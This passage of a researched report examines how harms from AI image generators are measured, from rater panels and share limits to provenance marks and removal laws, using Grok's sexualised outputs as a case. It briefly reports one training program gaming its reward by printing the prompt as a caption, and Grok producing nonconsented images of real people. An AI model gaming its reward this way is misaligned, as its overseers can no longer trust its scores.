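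Ghosh and colleagues held 14 interviews, with one or two people per country, so they can show that these harms occur but not how common they are. People don't always object to stereotypes of their own group. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), Swiss evaluators called every picture of their culture stereotypical but none demeaning, and Nigerian evaluators saw demeaning connotations in only 3% of theirs. A form that asks only whether a picture is stereotypical would miss whether people find it demeaning.

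*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) asks how communities want to appear as well as what offends them. The researchers worked with three disability organisations, two in Kenya and one in the US. In each, a designated representative consulted members, helped assemble 400 photographs, and then rated up to 300 generated pictures. Blind people in Kenya wanted braille displays drawn correctly and pictures of blind students getting an education, because many Kenyans think educating blind people is pointless.

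The researchers tested how well HPSv2, a reward model trained on the Human Preference Dataset, predicted the representatives' ratings of new pictures. Its rank correlations with those ratings were 0.14, 0.02 and 0.17, where 1 is a perfect match. A small AI model trained on each community's own ratings reached 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50. These correlations are modest, but they suggest that general taste is a poor guide to what these communities want and that training on a few hundred of their own ratings helps.

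### Do people pick the less stereotyped pictures?

Even people who value diversity may not choose the more diverse images. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite prompts to reduce stereotypes. By their automated measure, stereotyping fell by 51% to 69%, depending on the type of prompt. They then interviewed 17 people in the US and showed them the images from the original and rewritten prompts side by side.

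Participants preferred the revised set in 72 of 153 comparisons and the original in 66, and had no clear preference in 15. They often favoured pictures that felt familiar or looked pleasing, even when those matched the prompt less accurately.

Some of the revised pictures lost local detail or followed the request less closely, so choosing the original didn't always mean preferring the stereotype. Some participants, though from minorities themselves, also knew too little about other minorities to judge pictures of them. One who was unsure what Bangladeshi people look like relied on memories of Indian friends.

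Participants' explanations sometimes showed what a count of votes would have missed, such as a change of mind. One participant said at first that pictures of light-skinned Western women matched their idea of "a beautiful person". After seeing a more varied set, they preferred it and gave its mix of ethnicities and genders as a reason.

### What recruiting more people can't add

Varied raters are most useful when many people in some group share the missing knowledge. If 1 person in 100 knows why a gesture is offensive, a random panel of 32 has about a 28% chance of including someone who knows. A developer can raise that chance to nearly 100% by recruiting from a community where the knowledge is common.

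Consent is different because so few people know whether it was given. Perhaps 20 people know whether a particular woman agreed to a picture of herself. A random panel of 32 people from the US and UK would have less than a two-in-a-million chance of including one of them, and demographic quotas wouldn't help. Even the best-informed rater can only guess at captions that nobody has written yet, as some raters did when they imagined strangers mistaking red paint for blood.

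DIVE's raters couldn't detect a skew across separate outputs either. Each saw about 50 pictures, but these came from different prompts and several generators.

### How to avoid outvoting the people affected

Recruiting a rater who can recognise a harm achieves little if the others then outvote them. Suppose only members of a group that makes up 10% of raters can recognise a certain insult. A random panel of five includes at least one of them 41% of the time, but they form a majority less than 1% of the time. A panel of 30 includes at least one 96% of the time, but they practically never form a majority, so a majority vote discards their warnings.

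*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups considered some items unsafe that the majority called safe. Modelling each group's judgments separately recovered a sizeable share of those cases. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on labelling, describes a shift towards keeping the full spread of answers. A developer who does this still has to decide whether to block a given image.

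One alternative is to block a picture if any group finds it harmful, but this causes false alarms. If each group wrongly flags a harmless picture 5% of the time, independently of the others, five groups will block 23% of harmless pictures and thirty groups will block 79%. DIVE has only about one rating per picture from each of its 30 groups, so a single careless click could get a picture blocked. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, points out that with three raters, a two-to-one split could reflect different values or one person misreading the post.

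A better rule would be to ask more members of a group once any of them flags a picture. If 2 of 6 Latinx raters object to a picture, the developer could show it to 30 more Latinx raters before deciding. This costs much less than collecting 30 ratings from every group for every picture, and it distinguishes a shared objection from one person's mistake.

Someone still has to decide which group is affected, and whether its members can approve a picture as well as block it. In one DIVE case involving a racial slur against Black people, every Black rater called the picture safe and every other rater called it unsafe. A rule that lets any group block a picture would overrule the Black raters to protect them. Ghosh and colleagues recommend giving more weight to harms that fall on marginalised groups, which would favour the Black raters' view here if their "safe" ratings also got more weight.

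The three disability organisations avoided a vote by authorising one person to speak for each community. This is quick, and the representatives had consulted members first, but it puts a lot of trust in one person. Votes within a group can also go wrong. In *Back to the Communities*, the only Swiss German among the Swiss evaluators gave lower marks to pictures that presented Bavarian lederhosen as Swiss, and an average would have diluted the judgment of the person who knew the most about the subject.

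### Money and distress

DIVE paid each rater $22.50 for a session that lasted 37 minutes on average. That comes to about $14,300 for 637 raters, or $14 per picture, before platform fees. A company could easily afford that rate for a test set of a few thousand pictures, but not for every picture its users make.

Language models are cheaper than human raters, but the ones tested so far were poor substitutes. Rastogi and colleagues told a small model to answer as a member of each group, and its scores correlated at only about 0.23 with that group's ratings. Saakyan and colleagues had more success using models to choose which items to show people. On text, their better model scored 0.72 on a measure of accuracy where flagging everything would score about 0.67. Much stronger models now exist, so both results may be out of date.

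Rating pictures can also upset people. "Fear" and similar words came up 233 times in DIVE's comments, and one rater said a picture gave them "the chills". The form hid each picture until the rater chose to see it, and raters could skip pictures or leave. The team also recruited only people who had agreed in advance to studies with harmful content. That was right, but it probably excluded the people such pictures would hurt most, so DIVE's harm scores may be too low.

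The disability researchers went further and removed pictures of deformed bodies before the representatives saw them, so the researchers can't say whether their trained models would recognise such a picture as harmful.

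## What can be tested before release beyond single outputs?

Besides recruiting more varied raters, a developer can show them a whole set of outputs, a summary of many outputs, or one output with a caption. Some checks need no raters, such as a limit on each group's share of the outputs.

### Rating whole sets

In a set rating, people see several images made from the same prompt and judge them together. *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (Arabzadeh, Diaz and He, 2024) is a large early study of this kind. Annotators saw two grids of eight images, each from a different generator. They imagined that they and their coworkers needed a picture for a presentation, and chose which grid they would rather show the group. Three people judged each of 4,500 comparisons, taking 106 seconds on average.

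Agreement among annotators, where 1 is perfect, was 0.57 and 0.58 for prompts based on descriptions of photographs, and 0.33 for prompts from real users. If only the direction of the preference counts, agreement ranged from 0.41 to 0.62. So people can judge sets of images with fair to good consistency. But the question was about usefulness, not variety. A simple measure of how varied the images were didn't predict which grid people preferred, so they could easily prefer a grid of eight male engineers if the pictures are good.

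Asking people directly about variety works only if the question names the kind of variety. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, tested this on pairs of image sets with known answers. When asked only which set was more diverse, annotators were right 30% of the time for sets of four and 27% for sets of eight, no better than picking at random from "left", "right" and "equal". When the question named the attribute, such as the material of a chair, they were right 82.5% and 53.3% of the time. Having them count the variants in each set before answering raised accuracy on sets of eight to 77.9%.

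The main study used the counting form and collected most of the project's 24,591 judgments, at about 32 seconds each. Its prompts covered food, nature and objects, so it isn't evidence of how people judge faces. But the same mistake seems likely with faces, because eight men in eight different rooms look varied to someone who doesn't know the question is about gender.

*T-DIG* (Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026) lets users choose which attribute should vary across a set of images. One user, shown people at a table with laptops, asked for their ethnicity to vary. Raters then scored sets of four images from 1 to 10 for how much the requested attribute varied. The generators' ordinary sets averaged 2.4 to 3.9, though raters saw them beside sets made to vary, which probably lowered the scores. A high score means that the user got the requested variety, so a set showing four people of different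 ethnicities, each in a clichéd costume, could score 10.

*FairT2I* (2025) comes closer to a harm rating. Its 20 evaluators saw grids of nine images and scored "diversity", which included whether the images avoided stereotypes and fixed patterns. Because one score covers both, a low mark is hard to interpret. I would ask evaluators to count the women and judge stereotyping separately.

Counting also guards against errors of perception. People are good at sensing the average race and gender of a group of faces, according to *Feminist Social Vision*, but they overestimate how many belong to a minority. Kardosh and Sklar (2026) report in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* that when 45% of the faces were Black, viewers put the share above 50%. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) dispute in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals* that social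 knowledge adds to the error, but agree that people overestimate whatever is rare in a display. A rater who judges by eye may therefore approve a generator that depicts too few people from a minority.

Counting who appears in a small set of outputs can't reliably show whether a generator leaves a group out. A group that makes up 5% of the people a generator depicts will be missing from about two thirds of sets of eight.

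### One portrait made from many

A composite portrait can summarise far more images than fit in a grid. For *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) used Stable Diffusion XL, an older generator, to generate many portraits for each of 40 prompts, such as "a doctor" and "a felon". Software located 468 points on each face, discarded faces that were turned or tilted, and rotated, scaled and shifted the rest so that the eyes lined up. It then took the median colour value for each pixel across the aligned images, producing one slightly blurry face per prompt.

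Software classified only 6 of the 40 composites as women, including those for the nurse and the receptionist. The composites for criminal and marginalised roles had darker skin than those for white-collar roles.

Ding and colleagues then showed 291 Americans either the 40 portraits or a table of the gender shares and average skin tones behind them. Afterwards, participants rated how strongly groups of roles, such as white-collar jobs, skewed towards men or women and towards lighter or darker skin. Participants in both conditions noticed the main skews, and their answers to questions about comprehension and concern didn't differ significantly. Those who saw the portraits looked at them for 56.3 seconds, while those who saw the table looked at it for 82.7 seconds. The portrait viewers took about 1.4 seconds per image, less time than people took to vote in mobile apps.

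So a quick look can register an aggregate harm, as long as the display has already done the aggregating.

The study had no portraits from a balanced generator, so some participants may have reported the bias they expected AI to have. A stronger test would mix balanced and skewed generators and check whether viewers can tell them apart.

That test would probably expose a weakness of the median. Take a pixel on the jaw that has a brightness of 60 in bearded faces and 200 in clean-shaven ones:

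| Share of bearded faces | Median brightness | Average brightness |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60 | 61 |
| 51% | 60 | 129 |
| 49% | 200 | 131 |

The median face can have a beard even when nearly half the faces are clean-shaven. If an update to the generator lowers the share of bearded faces from 51% to 49%, the beard disappears. Real faces vary more than a simple split between bearded and clean-shaven, so the portrait would change slightly as the majority shrank, but nobody could tell the percentage of bearded faces from it. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the composite removes the spread and can erase a distribution with two peaks. They chose the median because it gives a sharper face than the average.

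Most of the researchers' first pictures for "receptionist" were clip art, which dominated the composite, so they removed the images that didn't look like photographs. The filter for usable faces could also distort the result if the generator garbles one group's faces more often than another's.

An easy improvement would be to print each group's share of the outputs under the portraits. People drawn in by a portrait could then see whether the man shown represents 51% of the outputs or 99%.

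### Limits on group shares

A distribution audit can determine whether a generator is released if the developer commits in advance to holding back any generator that exceeds a set threshold. *INFELM* (2025) provides two measures that could be used to set one. The first is the gap between each group's share of the outputs and a chosen reference. The second is how often a classifier's label contradicts the prompt, for instance when the prompt asks for a woman and the picture shows a man.

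Suppose a developer decides that men may appear in no more than 70% of the images for any of 100 jobs, and generates 400 images for each job. Passing a job with 280 or fewer men would be too lenient, because a job whose true share is 72% would pass about one time in five. A stricter rule requires the whole 95% margin of error to be below 70%, which allows at most 261 men.

The stricter rule can fail an acceptable generator by chance. A generator that draws 60% men for every job is well within the limit, but across 100 jobs it has about a 75% chance of failing at least one. The developer should therefore allow one retest with fresh images, and set the number of retests beforehand so that the team can't keep generating images until the generator passes.

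Software usually does the labelling, so a model should still meet the threshold when different software is used. Onoda and colleagues checked their training method this way by recomputing their fairness score for race using only images on which three labelling methods agreed. The score still rose from 0.284 to 0.695. This check doesn't rule out errors that all three methods share, and it excludes the faces that are hardest to label.

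A limit also covers only the prompts and traits on the list. If the developer tunes the generator on the same 100 prompts used in the test, passing is weak evidence of how the generator will handle other prompts, so someone else should keep part of the list from the developer. The developer still has to justify the choice of reference.

### Testing a reward model before training

Abdel Magid and colleagues used matched images to show that reward models can favour one group. A developer can require the same kind of test before using a reward model. The developer compares the model's scores for pairs of images that differ only in, say, the person's gender, and calculates the average difference.

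The acceptable score gap depends on the penalty strength β, because training to the optimum multiplies the odds of drawing a man by exp(score gap / β).

If β is 0.05 and the old generator draws men and women equally often, keeping men at or below 60% requires a gap of no more than

0.05 × ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.02

Measuring such a small gap takes many pairs. If the difference in score has a standard deviation of 0.3 across pairs, a margin of error of 0.01 requires about 3,500 pairs. The developer should also report each job separately, since a bias towards male pilots and one towards female nurses could average out to zero.

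People need to check that the reward-model pairs match. When Dai and colleagues had 12 volunteers rate sets of three matched images for stereotyping, they hid which version was which and shuffled the order. The same precautions would suit this check. The checkers should also look for specific differences, such as lighting or blur, because asking about general quality would bring back the preference for attractive faces.

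A reward model that passes a test on matched faces can still reward the wrong outputs during training. While training T-DIG, Khanuja and colleagues found that their program learned to have the prompt printed as a caption inside the image, which raised the score for matching the prompt. No set of matched faces would have revealed this, so the developer also has to count and inspect the new generator's outputs.

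### Changing the caption

A context test shows the same output to different people in different settings and measures what they come to believe. It addresses misleading context, which ratings of whole sets and counts don't.

The simplest version of the test hides the prompt from raters, because the raters Wang and colleagues studied often judged the prompt along with the image. Reactions to the image alone better predict its effect in a feed.

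A fuller version varies the caption. Suppose 200 people read a post claiming that a hospital has suspended a surgeon for operating drunk, and 30% believe it. Another 200 read the same post with a generated portrait of the surgeon, and 42% believe it, so the picture has added 12 percentage points. Without the text-only group, the developer couldn't separate the effect of the picture from that of the claim. A third group sees the portrait in an advert that calls it an illustration, which presumably misleads nobody. A cloned voice could be tested in an audiobook sample and in a voicemail supposedly from a relative.

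Published examples are scarce. There seems to be no experiment that puts one generated image under several captions, but a few come close.

In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans posts with misleading AI images that had already circulated. Some people saw the posts with a warning label and others without one. After a distracting task, everyone rated how much they believed the post's claim. Labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. Belief in the claim is the right outcome for a context test, but the experiments varied only the label, not the claim.

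In a survey of 1,354 people, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025, *That's another doom I haven't thought about*) varied whether images were AI-generated or human-made and whether the claims shown with them were true. Labelling the AI images reduced belief in false claims shown with them, but it also made people more hesitant about true claims shown with them and more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made images. A developer who tested only false claims with AI images would have seen the benefit and missed both side effects.

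Realistic pictures don't always persuade, so developers have to measure their effect against a text-only group. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* (Bünzli and Eppler, 2026) reports two experiments in which adding a highly realistic disaster image to a call for climate action stirred stronger emotions but didn't significantly raise people's willingness to make sacrifices. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes older research in which people more often accepted trivia about macadamia nuts when a photo of the nuts appeared beside it, but the paper's own experiment didn't reproduce the effect.

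Belief tests can also cover stereotypes. AlDahoul and colleagues measured what people believed about a group after seeing six faces chosen to be uniform or mixed. A developer could run the same experiment with six random outputs from its generator to measure the effect of the images it actually produces.

The main weakness of a context test is that the developer has to invent the captions. The test can show that a portrait makes a false story more believable, but not which stories people will attach to it or how often.

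### A review of an imaginary portrait generator

Suppose a company's generator turns a description or an uploaded photo into a staff portrait for a website. Raters give single portraits 4.6 out of 5, and their few complaints are about misshapen ears.

The reviewers then generate 400 portraits of "a surgeon", and 320 show men, far above the company's limit of 261. Raters who count the women in grids of eight would find an average of 1.6 per grid, and none in about one grid in six. For "a nurse", 320 of the 400 portraits show women. When the two jobs are pooled, the portraits look balanced, with 400 men and 400 women.

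The company plans to train the next version on a reward model that scores images of men in surgical dress 0.1 higher than matched images of women. With β at 0.05, training would push the share of male surgeons from 80% towards 97%. The composite portrait would hardly change, because it already shows a man.

| Fault | What would catch it | What could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Misshapen ears | Single-output rating | Composite portrait |
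| 80% of surgeons are men | Share limit, or set rating with a count | Single-output rating |
| Surgeons and nurses skew in opposite directions | Share limit for each job | Share pooled across jobs |
| "A woman surgeon" returns a man | Any check of picture against prompt | Count on neutral prompts |
| Reward model favours male surgeons | Matched pairs | Any rating of current outputs |
| Portrait makes a false story more believable | Context test | Share limit, set rating |
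| Customer uploads a photo without consent | None of these | All of these |

The company can fix most of these faults before launch by rebalancing the surgeons, correcting the reward model and labelling the portraits. It can't yet look for the misused photo, because no customer has uploaded one.

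## What can be checked only once people use the system?

Suppose the company launches its staff-portrait generator, and a customer uploads a photo of a school nurse he dislikes. He asks for a portrait in which she looks drunk, then posts it in a local Facebook group with the caption "On duty this morning".

By the afternoon, there is evidence of misuse, but no one has all of it. The company has the photo and the request, and Facebook has the caption and the account that posted it. The nurse knows she never agreed, and her colleagues know she was sober. Any check on a system in use has to get some of these facts to a person who can act on them, which requires someone to do more work or give up some privacy.

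### Counting what a generator publishes

Grok posted its images publicly on X, so outsiders could measure its output as a whole instead of collecting shocking examples. The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), which used a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made from December 29 to January 8. An AI tool labelled 12,995 of them (65%) as photorealistic sexualised images of people. If the same share held across all 4.6 million, Grok made about 3 million such images, or 190 a minute.

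The random sample is large enough that the margin of error is only 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 images. Labelling errors can matter more than this sampling error. The group reports an F1 score of 95% for its tool. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged images that really are sexualised, with recall, the share of sexualised images that the tool flags.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

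true number = flagged number × precision / recall

If precision and recall are both 95%, false alarms and misses cancel out and the 3 million figure is correct. But an F1 score of 95% could also come from perfect recall and 90.5% precision, which would make the true number 2.7 million. With perfect precision and 90.5% recall, it would be 3.3 million.

The estimate of 23,000 images of children is based on 101 images in the sample, which people reviewed by hand. Sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

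Others measured the same surge of sexualized images from Grok. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, had a Google model describe 20,000 images and checked 100 by hand. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used a much larger set and applied the result to the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days.

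| Source | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000, December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, January 1 to 7 | Sexualised women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, December 29 to January 8 | Sexualised people, swimwear included | 65% |

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Bouchaud found that 81% of the scantily dressed people were women, so about 43% of all the images showed women in minimal attire. That is close to the 41% in the newspaper's count, although the dates differ.

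TechSpot (2026) reports a calculation by the researcher Genevieve Oh that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. According to Indicator, the detection company Copyleaks found roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on December 31, an estimate it called conservative. This rate isn't directly comparable with the figure of 190 a minute, because Copyleaks counted a narrower category of images and only in the part of the stream it could observe.

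The Center for Countering Digital Hate's total of three million images is not a count of likeness misuse, because it could include images of people who used Grok to undress themselves as a joke, as well as people Grok invented. The Center didn't collect the prompts or the original photos, and it states that it did not assess consent.

Requests contain better evidence. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, of which 95.3% were replies. In 97.5% of those replies, the person mentioning Grok had not written the post above. One teenager posted a picture of herself and asked Grok to show her as a ballerina. Under the same post, other users asked for pictures of her that she hadn't requested, including one in an SS uniform, and Grok generated them. Her request differs from theirs only in the account name and the wording.

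Even so, 97.5% is not the rate of misuse, because many of those posts asked Grok a question instead of requesting a picture, and the author of a post may not be the person in the photo. Researchers could get better evidence by drawing a few hundred edited photos at random, tracing the people in them and asking whether they had agreed to the edits. Some wouldn't answer, but even partial responses would be a better guide to consent than whether a picture shows swimwear.

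Repeated sampling can also show whether a remedy works. Conger and colleagues found that after X's January restrictions, Grok largely did not fulfil requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on January 15. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the picture's direct web address could still open it.

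All of this depends on access to data. Outsiders couldn't sample the pictures people made privately in the Grok app. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked work on sexualised images by AlgorithmWatch, a research group. Musk also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its data collection. A court dismissed the suit, but his appeal was still pending when the center published its Grok estimate.

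Some places online are easier to study because their purpose is openly stated. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) measured a board on the forum 4chan where people ask others to make sexual fakes of real people. One program picked out the sexually explicit images, and others then looked among them for wholly generated pictures and for photos with only parts of the body altered. Of 200 random videos checked by hand, over 98% were AI-generated sexual content. The requests supply context that a picture lacks, but if the first program misses an image, the later ones never check it.

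### Asking the person

A consent check puts the question to the person instead of guessing from the picture. Sora 2's opt-in rule is one example.

For a voice, the developer can have the speaker read a sentence the software has just made up. A program then compares this recording with the sample the user wants to clone. The student's old birthday video fails because he never says the new sentence in it. A fraudster could clone the voice with another tool and have the clone read the sentence, so the developer also needs a way to detect clones. Repeated attempts also raise the risk. An impostor with a one in 1,000 chance of passing each time has a nearly 10% chance of getting through in 100 tries.

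A successful identity check doesn't show what the person agreed to. For example, the voice actors' signatures on their broad 2005 contracts were genuine. The new EU ban on sexual fakes requires explicit consent "for that generation or manipulation", as quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). A box ticked at sign-up may well not cover a sexual picture made months later.

Asking the person depicted to approve each finished output would come closer to that standard. A swimwear model could review forty catalogue pictures in a few minutes. But the same rule would let politicians veto satire about themselves, so a developer needs exceptions and someone to decide when they apply.

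Consent checks also restrict only people who use systems that have them. Anyone with a suitable computer can download a generator and run it without such checks, and people who run websites that sell fake nudes have no reason to ask for consent.

A likeness search runs on the platform where pictures appear. The nurse registers her face, and the platform compares new uploads with it and shows her the matches. She can sort them better than any rater because she knows which pictures are really of her and which she approved. The search can find pictures from any generator, including one with no safeguards. But she has to give the platform a scan of her face and look at whatever the search finds, and it won't find a picture in a private chat.

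### Watching accounts and requests

A single request to edit a photo of a woman to show her in a bikini could come from the woman herself. An account that uploads photos of sixty different women in an evening is much more suspicious, even if none of the photos would be suspicious on its own. A fashion shop might do the same, so a reviewer still has to ask what the pictures are for.

*Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience, gives an example of such patterns. The Centre's analysts collected 1,625 requests for abusive edits from one hour on January 7. Of these, 72% targeted women, and 98% of the requests targeting women were sexualised. More than half of the requests used similar or repeated wording, so the analysts argue that blocking a few phrases would stop much of the abuse.

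The analysts had to search by keyword, which helps explain why so many requests looked alike. Their figures cover only the abuse they searched for among users' requests to Grok. They also found two ways users were getting round the safeguards within 15 minutes of looking, so a list of blocked phrases would need constant revision.

Account information can also help trace users. CIR found at least partial locations for 16 of the 20 heaviest users, some of them in countries with laws against such images. Six of the 20 had joined X in 2025. The analysts note that charging for image generation makes users easier to trace through their payments, although users can sometimes pay in cryptocurrency, and that it also turns abuse into a paid feature.

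Monitoring can flag many innocent people. Suppose 1% of a million accounts misuse a generator, and a program flags 90% of those accounts and 2% of the rest. It flags 9,000 guilty accounts and 19,800 innocent ones, so more than two thirds of the people under review have done nothing wrong. To clear them, a reviewer may have to read requests that reveal an illness, a sexual interest or a political opinion. A government could also demand these records to identify someone who generated an insulting picture of its president.

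A company can reduce this loss of privacy by storing only the number of different faces an account uploads, and letting reviewers open that account's requests only when the number is unusually high. This check would miss a man who uploads a single photo of a nurse, because his count would be low.

Records also have to reach the authorities in a usable form. Harrison Dupré reports that, according to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, more than 90% of the reports of suspected child abuse material it receives from xAI are useless because they lack key information.

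### What a provenance record can carry

A provenance record describes how a piece of media was made. In one form, called signed metadata, the generator's software calculates a hash, a short string of characters derived from the contents of the file. It writes a note with the hash and the name of the tool, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the developer's public key, then recalculate the hash to see whether the contents have changed.

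Such a note is hard to forge, but it is easily lost because it is stored in the file separately from the picture data. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and a platform may remove it when compressing an upload.

A watermark is part of the picture itself. Suppose a generator shifts the colours slightly, so that a detector reads a fixed pattern of 64 ones and zeros. An unmarked picture will match about 32 of them by luck. If the detector requires at least 52 matches, it wrongly flags only about one unmarked picture in 4.4 million. Compression and cropping flip some of the digits:

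| Digits flipped | Average matches | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 100% |
| 10% | 57.6 | 99% |
| 25% | 48 | 16% |

Lowering the threshold would catch more damaged copies but cause more false alarms. Real watermarks are more elaborate but face the same trade-off. They can still work well in practice. For example, Google still found its watermark in the picture of the fake Jamaican hospital after the picture had spread across X.

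Jarovsky explains that Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of generators to put a machine-readable mark on their output. Providers whose systems were already on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to comply. The maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The mark has to be robust only as far as technically feasible, and the rule exempts tools that merely assist with standard editing.

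A mark helps viewers only after somebody checks it and tells them the result. Even then, the effect is modest, and most of the false belief remains. If belief follows a bell curve, the drop that Wittenberg and colleagues measured would move a typical viewer from the middle to about the 40th percentile of people who saw no label.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels had the side effect of increasing belief in false claims shown with human-made images. This could matter a lot, because only about 16% of the misleading images in the Community Notes data were AI-generated. If all misleading images got equal views, a label that lowered belief in claims with AI-generated images by five points but raised belief in claims with the other images by one point would do no net good.

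A provenance record also can't show whether the person pictured consented. The swimwear model's catalogue picture and the fake of the dental receptionist would carry the same mark. A missing mark doesn't prove that a photo is real. Someone could also use a genuine mark to mislead people by running a real photo of a massacre through an AI editor, changing a cloud, and then pointing to the watermark as proof that the massacre never happened.

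### Reports and removal

People depicted in fakes can report abuse and harm that other checks struggle to detect. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) describes a survey of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States, led by RMIT University. Seven percent had experienced this kind of abuse since turning 18, including having intimate AI images of them made or shared without their consent, or being threatened with the release of such images. Almost 87% of those affected reported harm to their health, relationships, work or finances.

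Men reported the abuse more often than women (10.2% to 3.8%), though women reported worse effects. In the Grok samples, by contrast, women were the large majority. The results can differ because the survey counted each person once, while a sample of pictures can include the same woman many times. The survey also included threats, and it missed people who didn't know that a fake of them existed.

Incident databases gather individual reports, but they can also introduce errors. *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in an OECD database, describes around 3 million of Grok's images as non-consensual. The figure matches an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which said it did not measure consent. The entry's text is labeled "AI generated". A researcher who relied on it would mistake a count of images showing revealing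 clothes for a count of non-consensual images.

Since May 19, 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove an intimate image published without consent, and any known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, according to an announcement by the FTC (2026), the US consumer-protection agency that enforces this requirement. The Act's criminal ban on knowingly publishing such images, real or synthetic, took effect when it became law on May 19, 2025, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2026).

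The FTC says in its guidance that the duty covers AI fakes and that people without an account on the platform must be able to use the process. A violation can cost a platform $53,088. The agency recommends giving each request a number and using hashes to stop removed pictures from being posted again. It also runs a website where victims can complain about platforms that don't comply.

The law is well suited to a picture that people keep reposting, but weaker against a generator that can make twenty new versions of the same fake in a few minutes. None is an identical copy, so the victim may have to find and report each one. The threat of a penalty also gives a platform good reason to remove a reported picture before checking the report, so someone could use a false report to take down a lawful picture.

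### Bans and risk assessments

The EU has gone further and banned some generators through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act published on July 24. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced its start on December 2. The ban covers systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activities without explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material.

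A provider breaks the rule if its system is meant for such material. It also breaks the rule if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material without major technical changes, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The text that Jarovsky quotes requires those safeguards to prevent misuse and to "correct observed or reported misuse". Passing a test before launch is therefore not enough, because the provider also has to respond to what people do with the system. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards.

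The ban is much narrower than the research definitions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted images of people in swimwear, but the law covers intimate parts and explicit activities, and it exempts edits that don't increase the exposure of intimate parts. The picture of the receptionist in a bikini may therefore be legal under this rule. The Commission's guidelines could settle some borderline cases. The draft is open for comment until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

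Enforcement has barely started. On the afternoon the EU's ban on AI nudification took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available there, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had drawn over 38 million visits in October, more than 6 million of them from the EU. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they stop such tools from spreading.

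A few hours is too short to judge a law, but the fines may do little to deter these sites. The maximum is the higher of €35 million and 7% of worldwide turnover, though for small companies it is the lower of the two. For a site with a turnover of €2 million, that is €140,000, and a regulator has to find the owner before imposing any fine.

Risk assessments are meant to make a platform look for harms before victims report them. After Grok's pictures had spread, the European Commission and Ireland's data protection authority both opened investigations into X. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) reports that the Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act because X may not have properly assessed the risks of Grok's image features before launching them in Europe. The Irish authority is examining, among other things, whether X carried out the assessment that privacy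 law requires.

An assessment can also be limited to one platform. CIR pointed out in January that Britain's Online Safety Act appeared to cover Grok's images when people generated them within X, but not when they used the separate Grok website, even to make the same picture of a woman.

### Who has to do the work?

| Check | Who does most of the work | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stream sampling | Researchers or a regulator | Access to outputs, preferably with requests |
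| Consent check | Developer and honest users | A reachable person who can answer |
| Likeness search | Platform and the person depicted | A scan of the person's face |
| Account monitoring | Developer or platform | Records of what users ask for |
| Provenance record | Developer, then platform | A mark that survives and a label people see |
| Removal duty | Victim, then platform | A victim who finds the picture |
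| EU ban | Developer, then regulator | A company the regulator can reach |
| Risk assessment | Platform, then regulator | An honest account before launch |

Removal duties place the greatest burden on the person pictured, who has the least power to prevent the harm. She has to find the picture, look at it and file a request, and the platform then has two days to remove it. At the rate the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated, Grok would have made about 547,000 more sexualised images in that time. A consent check loses the developer some customers and inconveniences honest users, but it applies before an image is made.

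Consent checks, monitoring and marks work best on companies that want to comply. For the rest, regulators have to act against the app stores, hosts and payment firms that their sites rely on, and victims will still need a way to get pictures removed.

Neither the Take It Down Act's removal duty nor the EU ban covers the school nurse's portrait, because it is not intimate. A watermark could show her neighbours that the picture is AI-generated, if Facebook labels it. Otherwise she has to hope that someone in the group tells her about it.
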